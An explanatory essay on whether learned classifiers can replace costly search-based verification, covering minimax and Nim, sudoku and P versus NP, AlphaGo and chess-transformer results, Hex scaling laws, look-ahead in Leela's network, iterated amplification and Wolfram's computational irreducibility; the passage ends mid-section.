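# Can learned classifiers replace search-based verification of outputs?

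## What a classifier would have to replace

Verification means deciding whether an output is right, such as whether a chess move keeps the win, a program meets its specification, a proof holds, or a paragraph of history is true. Some of these checks take little computation. Others require a search-based check, which takes much more because it explores possibilities or does the underlying work, for example by playing out the replies to a move or running the program on many inputs. A learned evaluator, a trained neural network that scores an output in a single pass, could replace this search. When the score is a class, such as correct or incorrect, the network is a classifier.

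Learned classifiers are attractive mostly because they need less computation than searches. A developer training a language model may want millions of verdicts, so it matters whether each check takes a minute or a millisecond. If the developer runs many searches once, while training the classifier, and the classifier learns to predict what further searches would return, the computation is spread over every later use. Engineers call this amortisation. People disagree about when the predictions are good enough to replace the searches, and for which purposes.

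### A search worked by hand

Board games are the easiest place to begin because their rules fix the ground truth (the correct verdict), whatever any checker reports. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the game theory result that every position in a game like chess, with no dice and no hidden information, is a forced win for one side, a forced win for the other, or a draw. A win for the player to move scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw 0.

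In a very small game, the player chooses move A or B, the opponent makes one reply, and the game ends. After A, the two possible replies lead to +1 and −1 for the player. After B, they lead to 0 and +1. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the player, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. The player picks B, and the position is worth 0. This method, called minimax, works back from the end of the game, taking the minimum where the opponent chooses and the maximum where the player does. A single reply can determine a move's value, so A would still be worth −1 if ninety-nine replies led to +1 and only one led to −1.

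Search is hard because the tree grows so quickly. With 35 legal moves a turn, a usual estimate for chess, looking six turns ahead means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines. Shannon assumed 30 moves a turn and got roughly a billion evaluations, which at one per microsecond would take more than 16 minutes for each move. Searching from the opening position to the end of a typical game would involve some 10^120 lines. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need around 10^43 entries. Later programs prune branches that cannot affect the result. At best this cuts the work to roughly the square root of the full count, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

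One pass through a network takes the same amount of computation no matter how many moves remain in the game. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, an engineer who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, mentions networks of about ten layers and perhaps 3 million parameters. To replace search, a classifier would have to use a computation of that size to reproduce the result of a vastly larger one.

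In at least one game, a far smaller computation can replace search. Nim is played with piles of matches, and Shannon describes an exact rule for evaluating any position. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, stacks the numbers as if to add them, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move has lost; otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player to move has lost. Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and doubted that anyone would find one, given how arbitrary the game's rules are. He offered an approximation instead, which counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, then adjusts for weak pawns and mobility. He wrote that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that some position probably contradicts any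 of them.

### Checks on text and code

Outside games, people use several quite different procedures, and they differ in what a pass establishes.

The usual way to check code is to run tests. Tests give a firm result only for the inputs they cover, so a wrong program can pass. For mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean examine each step of a proof written in a formal language. A formal proof is an example of a certificate, which is extra material supplied with an output so that an exact check takes little computation. The work shifts to whoever writes the proof, and someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that programmers and mathematicians already check model-written work in these two ways. He predicts that other knowledge workers will follow, with documents that carry a checklist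 of properties, such as accurate claims and consistent logic, that language models have verified. That would be a considerable change, because a model's judgement would replace an exact procedure.

Factual writing usually requires looking up sources. This can be slow, and a source may be wrong or support only part of the claim. An easier check is to generate many answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Agreement is weak evidence when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. *Networks of Networks* (2024), a paper on systems built from many language-model calls, discusses earlier findings that taking a vote over more answers can lower accuracy on hard questions, where the model's chance of a correct answer is below one half.

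In the same paper, the benefit of having a model judge its own answers varied by subject. GPT-4-Turbo, a model now long superseded, answered multiple-choice exam questions three times with explanations, then judged those answers one by one. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.0% in high-school mathematics but went from 93.3% to 92.9% in high-school geography. High starting scores in geography left less room to improve, but the paper's explanation is also plausible: a judge can work through algebra again, whereas a claim about a capital city gives it little to work through. If the model doesn't know the fact, somebody has to look it up.

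### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Many outputs are hard to produce but easy to check, and for these a learned evaluator has little to offer. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but checking it only requires looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

The opposite claim, that a set of clues has no solution, comes with no finished grid to inspect. The obvious way to confirm it is to rule out every possible filling. A solver can do this quickly for one ordinary puzzle, but claims of this form can take far more computation. In *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) set out to show that no puzzle with only 16 clues has a unique solution. Their program went through every completed grid, counting equivalent grids once, and searched each for a 16-clue puzzle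 with that grid as its only solution. The search lasted a year and used about 800 processor-years. An earlier version of the program would have needed over 300,000.

In computer science, P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, formally in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The Conversation's *Millennium Prize* describes NP as the set of problems for which there is an efficient demonstration whenever the answer is "yes". For example, a filled-in grid demonstrates that a sudoku has a solution. The definition doesn't require an efficient demonstration when the answer is "no", which is why it can be harder to check that a sudoku has no solution. Forced wins in chess look harder still, because the claim is that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on to mate.

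Whether P and NP are the same set is a famous open problem. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that NP contains everything in P, since solving a problem is one way of verifying the answer. A letter in American Scientist (2006) corrects the common belief that the effort needed to solve NP problems must grow exponentially. It points out that many are easy, and that nobody has proved how hard the hard ones are.

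The labels also describe the worst case, meaning performance on the hardest possible input of a given size. A problem can be much easier in the typical case, meaning performance averaged over inputs from some stated distribution. Finding the shortest tour through a list of places is a standard hard problem, yet the mathematician Bill Cook and his colleagues found a walk through 49,687 British pubs and proved that it was the shortest. Cryptographers, however, pick their problems to be hard on typical inputs too. So a network may still do well on the inputs someone cares about despite a worst-case result, but a good average score doesn't show that it is right about every input.

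An output can be hard to verify for reasons other than the resources required. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong forum post, objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category. A commenter says that tasks whose only difficulty is the resources needed to verify them will likely be automated much sooner than the others. This section is about those tasks. They have a verification procedure that somebody could run on at least a sample of outputs, and a classifier can be trained on the results.

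### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers train classifiers the same way in most fields. They collect outputs, run the compute-intensive check on each, and store the result as a label. The network takes an output and estimates the probability p that the output is correct. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, commonly −log p when the label is "correct" and −log(1−p) when it is "incorrect", so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. AlphaGo's value network, which predicts the winner from a position, is a classifier of this kind, with the results of finished games as labels.

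Because the labels come from a checker, the network learns the checker's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. If a weak test suite passes broken programs, a network that imitates it perfectly will pass them too.

The developer turns p into a decision by setting a threshold. Raising it reduces false accepts (bad outputs passed) but increases false rejects (good outputs refused). How much each error matters depends heavily on how common good outputs are, as figures from *Networks of Networks* illustrate. The paper tested GPT-4o on splitting numbers into two three-digit prime factors, then used the same model to judge proposed answers. The model was prompted to judge, with no special training, though a computer could have checked the answers by multiplying the factors. The judge accepted about 97% of correct factorisations and rejected about 90% of wrong ones.

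Only 3.7% of the proposals were correct. At those rates, out of 1,000 proposals, the judge would pass 36 of the 37 right ones and about 96 of the 963 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The complete system made ten attempts at each number and returned the first that the judge accepted. It was correct 36.6% of the time, so most of its final answers were wrong even though the judge was right nine times in ten. Its accuracy was still about ten times that of a single attempt. It was also higher than the roughly 21% that the quoted rates would predict if errors were independent, so those rates are probably only a rough guide to how the judge behaved in that run.

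### Ranking, screening and certifying

How good an evaluator must be depends on whether a developer wants it to rank candidates, screen them or certify one of them. Shannon's design for a chess program already had formulas for ranking and screening.

The program uses his point count to compare positions and choose the one with the higher score, so an error matters only when it changes the order near the top. If every score were too high by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

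A second formula in Shannon's design screens moves before the search examines them. The search still checks whatever gets through, so a false accept wastes little more than some computing. A false reject is worse because nothing downstream will recover the lost move. Shannon warned against screening out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong.

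Certifying means issuing the final verdict on one output, with no further check. In chess, only a search that covers every relevant reply can do this. The sudoku project shows that good reasons to believe a claim can fall short of certifying it. If a 16-clue puzzle existed, adding one clue to it in every possible way would produce 65 different 17-clue puzzles with the same solution. Collectors had found nearly 50,000 17-clue puzzles, apparently almost all that exist, and no completed grid was the solution to more than 29 of them. McGuire and colleagues write that a 16-clue puzzle already looked unlikely before they started. That argument is enough to decide whether a casual search for one is worthwhile, but they wanted a proof, so they still ran the full search.

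### Three ways to fail

A compact function that gives the right verdicts may not exist. Nim has one, but nobody has found an exact one for chess. An extreme case is a test in *Networks of Networks* where one program picks a random number and models try to guess it. A judge who sees only the guesses has no advantage, because they don't contain the information needed for the verdict.

Alternatively, a compact function may exist but training may not find it. This might happen with Nim, where taking a single match from a position that is lost for the player to move leaves a winning position for the next player, so positions that look almost identical have opposite verdicts. A method that learns from resemblances between examples may get little help from them, even though the rule for who wins fits in a sentence.

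The remaining possibility is that training finds a function that works on familiar inputs and fails on others. Shannon's point count fails this way in the middle of a queen exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead but about to lose the advantage. Jang describes a similar risk in Go. If programs always resign early during training, the value network can lose its ability to judge late positions, and the search that relies on it then fails too. Selection makes the problem worse, because a developer who generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score is also unintentionally searching for outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

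Proponents of the three main views on replacing search differ largely in which of these failures they take most seriously. People who think search can be compressed into a network expect a usable function to exist for most inputs that matter in practice, so they see training as the main obstacle. Those who hold that some checks have no shortcut doubt that the function exists at all. They often appeal to computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can obtain a process's result substantially faster than by running it step by step. Others would let a classifier guide a search but not certify its result. They can grant that the network is usually right, but they worry about unfamiliar inputs and inputs that reached the classifier because they scored well.

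## The view that search can be compressed into a network

A ten-layer network applies ten successive rounds of computation to a Go board and then gives its answer. A game played to the end under computer rules can last 300 moves, with up to 361 choices at each. In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang finds it mysterious that such a short computation can replace such a deep search, and he considers this the most profound thing about AlphaGo. He expects that a network trained only to copy strong players' moves would beat most people without searching.

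Strong human players do something similar. They agree that a game is over dozens, sometimes a hundred, moves before the end because both players can see who has won. According to Jang, a player's experience works like a value network, so a glance replaces imagining a huge number of continuations.

Jang thinks the lesson applies beyond games. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which replaces a physical simulation that takes a great deal of computation. He hopes networks can do the same for large-scale features of the weather, though he and Dwarkesh Patel, the host, don't expect this to work for hash functions, which are designed to scramble their input. Jang suggests that if small networks can approximate solutions to problems this hard, worst-case hardness may be the wrong measure of what computers can usefully do. He doesn't claim that a network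 solves Go, since it doesn't give an exact optimum, or that these results prove anything about P and NP.

Patel replies that the problems people care about usually have structure, which makes them easier than the worst case. That seems enough to explain the success in Go. Hardness results also describe how the work grows as inputs get larger, and a Go board stays at 19 by 19, so a strong Go network does not contradict them. Supporting Jang's argument requires evidence of how close the approximation comes and how much computation it takes, and researchers have measured both.

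### How AlphaGo divides the work

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that the full search tree for Go has about 250^150 sequences of moves, based on about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game. AlphaGo reduces the number of turns it must search with a value network, which estimates the winner from a given position so that the search can stop there. It reduces the number of moves it considers per turn with a policy network, which assigns each legal move a probability so that the search can concentrate on a few of them.

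Both networks work inside a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one position at a time. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards. At every step the program takes the move with the highest score, which in the form Jang gives is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value in the search so far, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the value network on it, and uses the estimate to update the averages along the path that led there. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

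Suppose a position has had 16 visits and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 12 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.68. Move B has a probability of 0.3, three visits and an average of 0.55, so it scores 0.85. Move C has a probability of 0.1, one visit and an average of 0.30, so it scores 0.50. The next simulation goes to B, even though the policy network gave A a higher probability. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search will keep choosing B only if its average value stays high enough.

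In the first AlphaGo, the policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started from random play and used the search itself as the source of training data. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop. A single network produces both the move probabilities p and the forecast v of the winner. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and at the end of the game it adds the actual winner, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

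(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small term that discourages large weights. The first part penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises giving a low probability to moves that the search visited often.

If the search in the example ended with 25% of its visits on A, 70% on B and 5% on C, those shares would become the new target for p. The next time a similar position came up, the network would propose B immediately, and the search could use its simulations to look for a better move. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher". According to Jang, once the network has absorbed the benefit of the first thousand simulations, another thousand start from there.

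Jang gets the value estimates working on finished games before using much computation on search, because poor value estimates can make the search worse than the network alone. The winners z matter for the same reason. The rules of Go determine them, whereas the visit shares π come from a search that the network guided.

### What one pass retains

Silver and Huang's team compared the value network with rollouts, the procedure it was meant to replace. In a rollout, a program quickly plays a game from a given position to the end, and averaging many rollouts was the usual way to judge a Go position. On positions from human expert games, one pass of the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts by a fast, weak policy. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. Few results support the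 compression view so directly, but the rollouts were themselves estimates, so the network matched another approximation, not the exact value of the position.

Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so when the researchers trained the network on whole games, it memorised the outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Amortisation in this case meant generating about 30 million games of self-play and taking one labelled position from each. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

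At first, AlphaGo played best when it combined its value network with rollouts. With the value network alone, it was stronger than every other Go program of the time, but a version that weighted the network and rollouts equally won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two evaluations complemented each other. Later versions dropped rollouts and became much stronger, and Jang also left them out of his rebuild. Better training seems to have removed the need for rollouts.

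Without any search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program then available, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. But it guided AlphaGo's search less well than the weaker network trained only on human moves. The researchers thought this was because people choose a more varied set of promising moves, while training to win had concentrated the network on a single best one.

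Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program, with five seconds a move, reached 5,185. The raw network, which played whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

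The same tournament included the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With its search spread over 176 graphics processors, it was rated 3,144. The raw AlphaGo Zero network was rated only 89 points lower, so it would be expected to win more than a third of their games. Within about two years, a single pass through a network had nearly matched the best search-based Go program of 2015, but the newer network combined with search was far stronger than either. Whether a network can replace search therefore depends on which search it is compared with. A network alone may meet a fixed standard, but a developer who wants the best verdict available will still gain from adding search.

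AlphaGo Zero's training hints at what is hard to compress into a network. A ladder is a capturing sequence in Go that can run across the whole board, with each move more or less forced. People learn ladders early, by following the moves one at a time. AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than many subtler ideas, which surprised its developers. This is probably because a ladder requires a long chain of dependent steps, and a network has only as many steps as it has layers.

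### Fifteen billion verdicts on chess moves

Go and chess engines call their networks many thousands of times in a search, so developers keep the networks fast. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could do without search if speed didn't matter. They took their verdicts from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, which combines a deep tree search with a small, fast evaluation network.

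The DeepMind researchers took 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and extracted every distinct position. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They sorted the win percentages into 128 equal classes, each a little under one percentage point wide, and trained the network as a classifier that predicted the class of Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. Training gave partial credit for neighbouring classes, because predicting 61% when the label is 62% is a small mistake.

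The largest network was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, it scored every legal move separately and played the one with the highest expected win percentage. Each score took one pass through the network, so choosing a move in a game took about 30 passes.

Memorisation cannot explain much of the result. Chess games reach unfamiliar positions within a few moves, and only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training. The table gives Ruoss and colleagues' main figures. AlphaZero is DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on it. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

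| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind transformer, 136 million | none | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
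| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, source of the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It was rated 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its labels, which implies that it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Their puzzle scores look closer, at 95.4% and 99.8%, but the network failed 23 times as often (4.6% of puzzles, against 0.2% for Stockfish). That difference may not matter to someone who wants a strong opponent, but the failure rate is the more relevant measure for someone who wants to rely on each verdict.

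Larger networks did better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that added 40. Even if every further doubling added another 40, closing the remaining gap would take ten more. The researchers say they don't know whether scale would close it or whether the network needs a different design. They also varied the depth of a small network while keeping its parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If extra layers allowed deeper internal search, one might have expected accuracy to keep rising at 32 layers. However, the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so small differences in this experiment deserve little weight.

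The study's best-known figure is the network's Lichess rating of 2895 against human players in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was 2299. The researchers offer several possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games that a program would keep playing, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

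The system that earned the rating against humans also sometimes used search. Stockfish's labels gave every forced mate a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five fell into the same class. With several moves tied at the top and no memory of its previous plan, the network could evaluate every move correctly and still switch between ways of winning until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers had the program call Stockfish whenever the network scored its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, the program played Stockfish's choice among those five moves.

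Members of the Leela community objected that strong chess without search was not new. The table supports them, since Leela's value network alone was rated 119 points above DeepMind's largest transformer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Leela's developers wanted to build the strongest player, while they themselves wanted to see how far ordinary supervised training could copy a search algorithm. Leela's networks also learn from search, because their training games come from self-play with tree search. The objection therefore undermines the study's claim to be first but slightly strengthens the case that search can be compressed into a network.

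*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network of 243 million parameters designed around the geometry of a chessboard. It was trained on 500 million games that an earlier Leela-style network had played with search. When it played the top move from a single pass, its rating was 2347, about 50 points above that of DeepMind's model, and it used roughly a thirtieth of the computation per move. Scoring every legal move raised its rating to 2385, and it solved 97.6% of the puzzles this way. Building knowledge of chess into the design thus saved far more computation than adding parameters had.

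Monroe and Chalmers also describe a game in which a related network, playing with search for Leela, reached a fortress against Stockfish. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, however many moves it has. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the position as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation still showed a decisive advantage for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' network, in one pass, gave the position a 76% chance of being a draw, and the game was drawn. The developers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows that a search with limited depth isn't ground truth. If a network had correctly disagreed with Stockfish about such a position in the DeepMind study, its answer would have been counted as an error.

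### The price of replacing search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombus-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to that size, so it provided a fixed standard for measuring the models.

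On the 9×9 board, using ten times as much computation for training let Jones cut the search at each move by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. The extra training reduces total computation only if the developer uses the network often enough. Suppose the original training takes as much computation as a million searches. Ten times as much training adds the equivalent of nine million searches, and each later use saves fourteen fifteenths of a search, so the savings match the extra training after about 9.6 million uses. A laboratory that needs hundreds of millions of verdicts would save a great deal of computation, but a mathematician with one conjecture to check would use more.

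Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, because a search deals with only one position while training has to prepare for all the positions that might arise. The trade-off between them turned out to be close to even. However, this result applies to one game on small boards, and each extra row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by seven. At that rate, the ten steps from a 9×9 board to a 19×19 one would multiply it by more than 280 million, though Jones didn't test boards that large. The perfect players also combined their networks with search, examining 64 positions at each move.

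These figures qualify Jang's doubt about worst-case hardness. A network can replace a great deal of search on a board of fixed size, but the game's difficulty still shows in the additional training needed as the board grows.

Later work supports part of this view. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from the same two games to DeepMind's programs. If the pattern carried over to Go and chess, which the paper leaves open, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have played better for the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. Their developers had good reasons to keep the networks small, since smaller networks take less computation for each position, which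 matters when a search has a time limit. The raw AlphaGo Zero network's rating of 3,055 may therefore be well below what one pass through a larger network could achieve.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network with a high rating might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might work through some of the moves to come. The rating doesn't show which. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the network as a check, because pattern recognition is more likely to fail on positions that only look ordinary.

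*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers took chess puzzles with one winning line and tested whether the network held information about the third move in it, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network was choosing the first move partly because of the third, the numbers for the square where the third move lands should affect that choice.

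To find out, they ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. In the tenth layer, doing this to the third move's square reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a small classifier to read the network's internal numbers, and it predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

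Jenner and colleagues drew their evidence from positions picked to reveal look-ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The effects were strongest when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as in a sacrifice. The researchers say they don't claim the network looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, where it becomes faint, and found signs that the network processes alternative lines as well as the best one. How much it looks ahead varies with the type of position. At 35 legal moves a turn, a full tree seven moves deep has over 60 billion lines, so the network can be following only a tiny part of it. Training seems to have produced a short, narrow search that is good at selecting which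 lines to follow. This is encouraging for the compression view, though Stockfish searches much deeper than seven moves.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report a more awkward finding about the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. At each layer, they read off the move the network would have played if the computation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared before the output. Selecting puzzles much as Jenner's team had, they found 8,648 of these forgotten solutions, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

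One of the network's 15 layers might pick the right move by luck, so the researchers kept only cases where the network, when shown the later positions, gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves. When they repeated the earlier tests, look-ahead was working much as it did in solved puzzles. In the last stage of the computation, however, the network shifted towards safe, quiet moves, whereas the lost solutions were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this shift, it played the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

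Sandmann and colleagues found that the search would have put almost all of its weight on the correct move, so the training target doesn't explain the mistake. Training on average performance had apparently made a preference for safety, which is right in most positions, strong enough to override a correct calculation in rare ones. A little search could have caught most of these errors. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the policy output chose. But to use those ratings, a program has to make the candidate moves and run the network again on the resulting positions.

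### From tree search to assisted judgement

A game of Go ends with a score, but no such score exists for whether a long legal argument is sound or a large program is safe to run. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar training loop for such questions, called iterated amplification. A person helped by the current model acts as a slow judge, replacing the tree search. A fast model learns to imitate the judge, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate its search.

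A judge who has to decide whether a large program is safe to run can split the question into smaller ones, such as whether each part deletes files or sends data elsewhere, and have copies of the model answer them. The judge then combines the answers into a verdict. This stage is called amplification because the judge and the copies together can handle questions that neither could handle alone. In the distillation stage, the developer trains the model to produce the combined verdict in one pass. The improved model then helps the judge with harder questions in the next round. If every verdict draws on 20 smaller ones, after three rounds a single pass replaces as many as 8,000 small judgements. Jones applies the same term to games, calling AlphaZero's self-play loop an "amplification process".

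Such a loop can work in games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion, without any person judging its positions. Games also show that a fast imitation can keep much of a slow procedure's ability, and that its speed can improve the next round of the slow procedure.

The training loop in Go had a correction that assisted judgement lacks. Every game ended with a winner under the rules, and training pulled the value estimates towards those results. Jang warns that tree search will eventually fail if nothing ties its values to real outcomes. A model that imitates a judge has only the judge's verdicts to learn from, and the judge relies on answers from an earlier copy of the model. Suppose each of the 20 smaller answers is wrong 2% of the time, the errors are independent, and one wrong answer is enough to spoil the verdict.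 About a third of the verdicts will then be wrong, and the next model will learn from them. A judge who can spot bad answers will do much better, but board games provide no evidence about how often people can spot them, and the scheme depends on this.

Improvement is also harder to measure for assisted judgement. DeepMind could tell that search improved AlphaGo Zero's network because the program with search won its matches. A developer testing assisted judgement needs some questions whose answers are known independently, and these will tend to be the easier ones.

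Even a successful imitation will probably fall short of the judge, as DeepMind's chess network fell short of Stockfish. That may be acceptable for a model that supplies millions of training signals, where an occasional error does little harm. But if a distilled judge behaved as Leela's network did on the forgotten puzzles, it would tend to return the verdict that is usually right, even when its own intermediate computation had found the exception. Catching those exceptions is a large part of the reason for using a slow judge.

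## The view that some checks have no shortcut

In a Go ladder, each move depends on the one before it, which is probably why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. Other checks require much longer chains of dependent steps. People who doubt that a network can replace these checks argue that some chains cannot be shortened, so the only way to get the result is to go through every step.

### Computational irreducibility

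Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, came to this idea through cellular automata. The simplest kind consists of a row of black and white cells and a fixed rule that produces each new row from the last. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he recalls running every rule of one simple type on a computer in 1981. He had assumed that simple rules would behave simply, so the complex behavior of one of them, Rule 30, surprised him.

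Rule 30 sets a cell's next colour by looking at the cell and its two neighbours. One condition is that the left neighbour is black. The other is that the cell itself, its right neighbour, or both are black. If exactly one condition holds, the cell becomes black, and otherwise it becomes white. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
row 0   .....#.....
row 1   ....###....
row 2   ...##..#...
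row 3   ..##.####..
row 4   .##..#...#.
row 5   ##.####.###
```

The middle cell of row 2, for example, is white because both conditions held in row 1.

Parts of the pattern are easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, the two cells at the left edge are always black, the third is white, and the fourth is white in even rows and black in odd ones. We therefore know that the fourth cell of row 1,000,000 is white without computing the rows in between. The middle column has no known pattern of this kind. The obvious way to find its colour in row 1,000,000 is to work out all the rows above, which contain about a trillion cells.

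Wolfram calls such behaviour computationally irreducible. He argues that predicting a system is itself a computation and that, by his Principle of Computational Equivalence, this computation can be no more sophisticated than the system's own, so the predictor cannot systematically "jump ahead". He also argues that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that are predictable with limited effort, such as the left edge of Rule 30. Wolfram thinks science has mostly worked inside these pockets. He thinks machine learning may help people find more of them but will never remove the need for step-by-step computation elsewhere.

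The principle is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem. It also doesn't clearly imply that shortcuts are impossible. Two computations can be equally sophisticated, in the sense that each can simulate the other, even though one takes far fewer steps.

In 2024 Wolfram tested a neural network on a cellular automaton that mixes simple and complex behaviour. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and it trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the top half of a pattern, it predicted the bottom half. Its predictions were basically right where the behaviour was simple, but often only "vaguely right" where it was complex, with errors in the details that made everything after them worse. Longer training helped. Wolfram expected little further improvement from it but couldn't rule it out, because the error had sometimes dropped suddenly.

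This is weak evidence for irreducibility. The network had to continue the pattern for only a few dozen steps, and 59 layers may be nearly enough to run the rule directly for that long, so training may have failed to find a function that the network could represent. In another test in the same essay, a small network learned part of a sine curve well but could not continue it, and making the network larger did not solve the problem. Since a sine curve is highly predictable, a network's failure to predict a process does not show that the process has no shortcut.

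### What has been proved

Computer scientists have firmer results about Rule 110, a close relative of Rule 30. In Rule 110, a cell becomes white if it and its right neighbour are both white, or if it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it becomes black. Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites this as the reason that finding a cell's colour in row N requires simulating every step.

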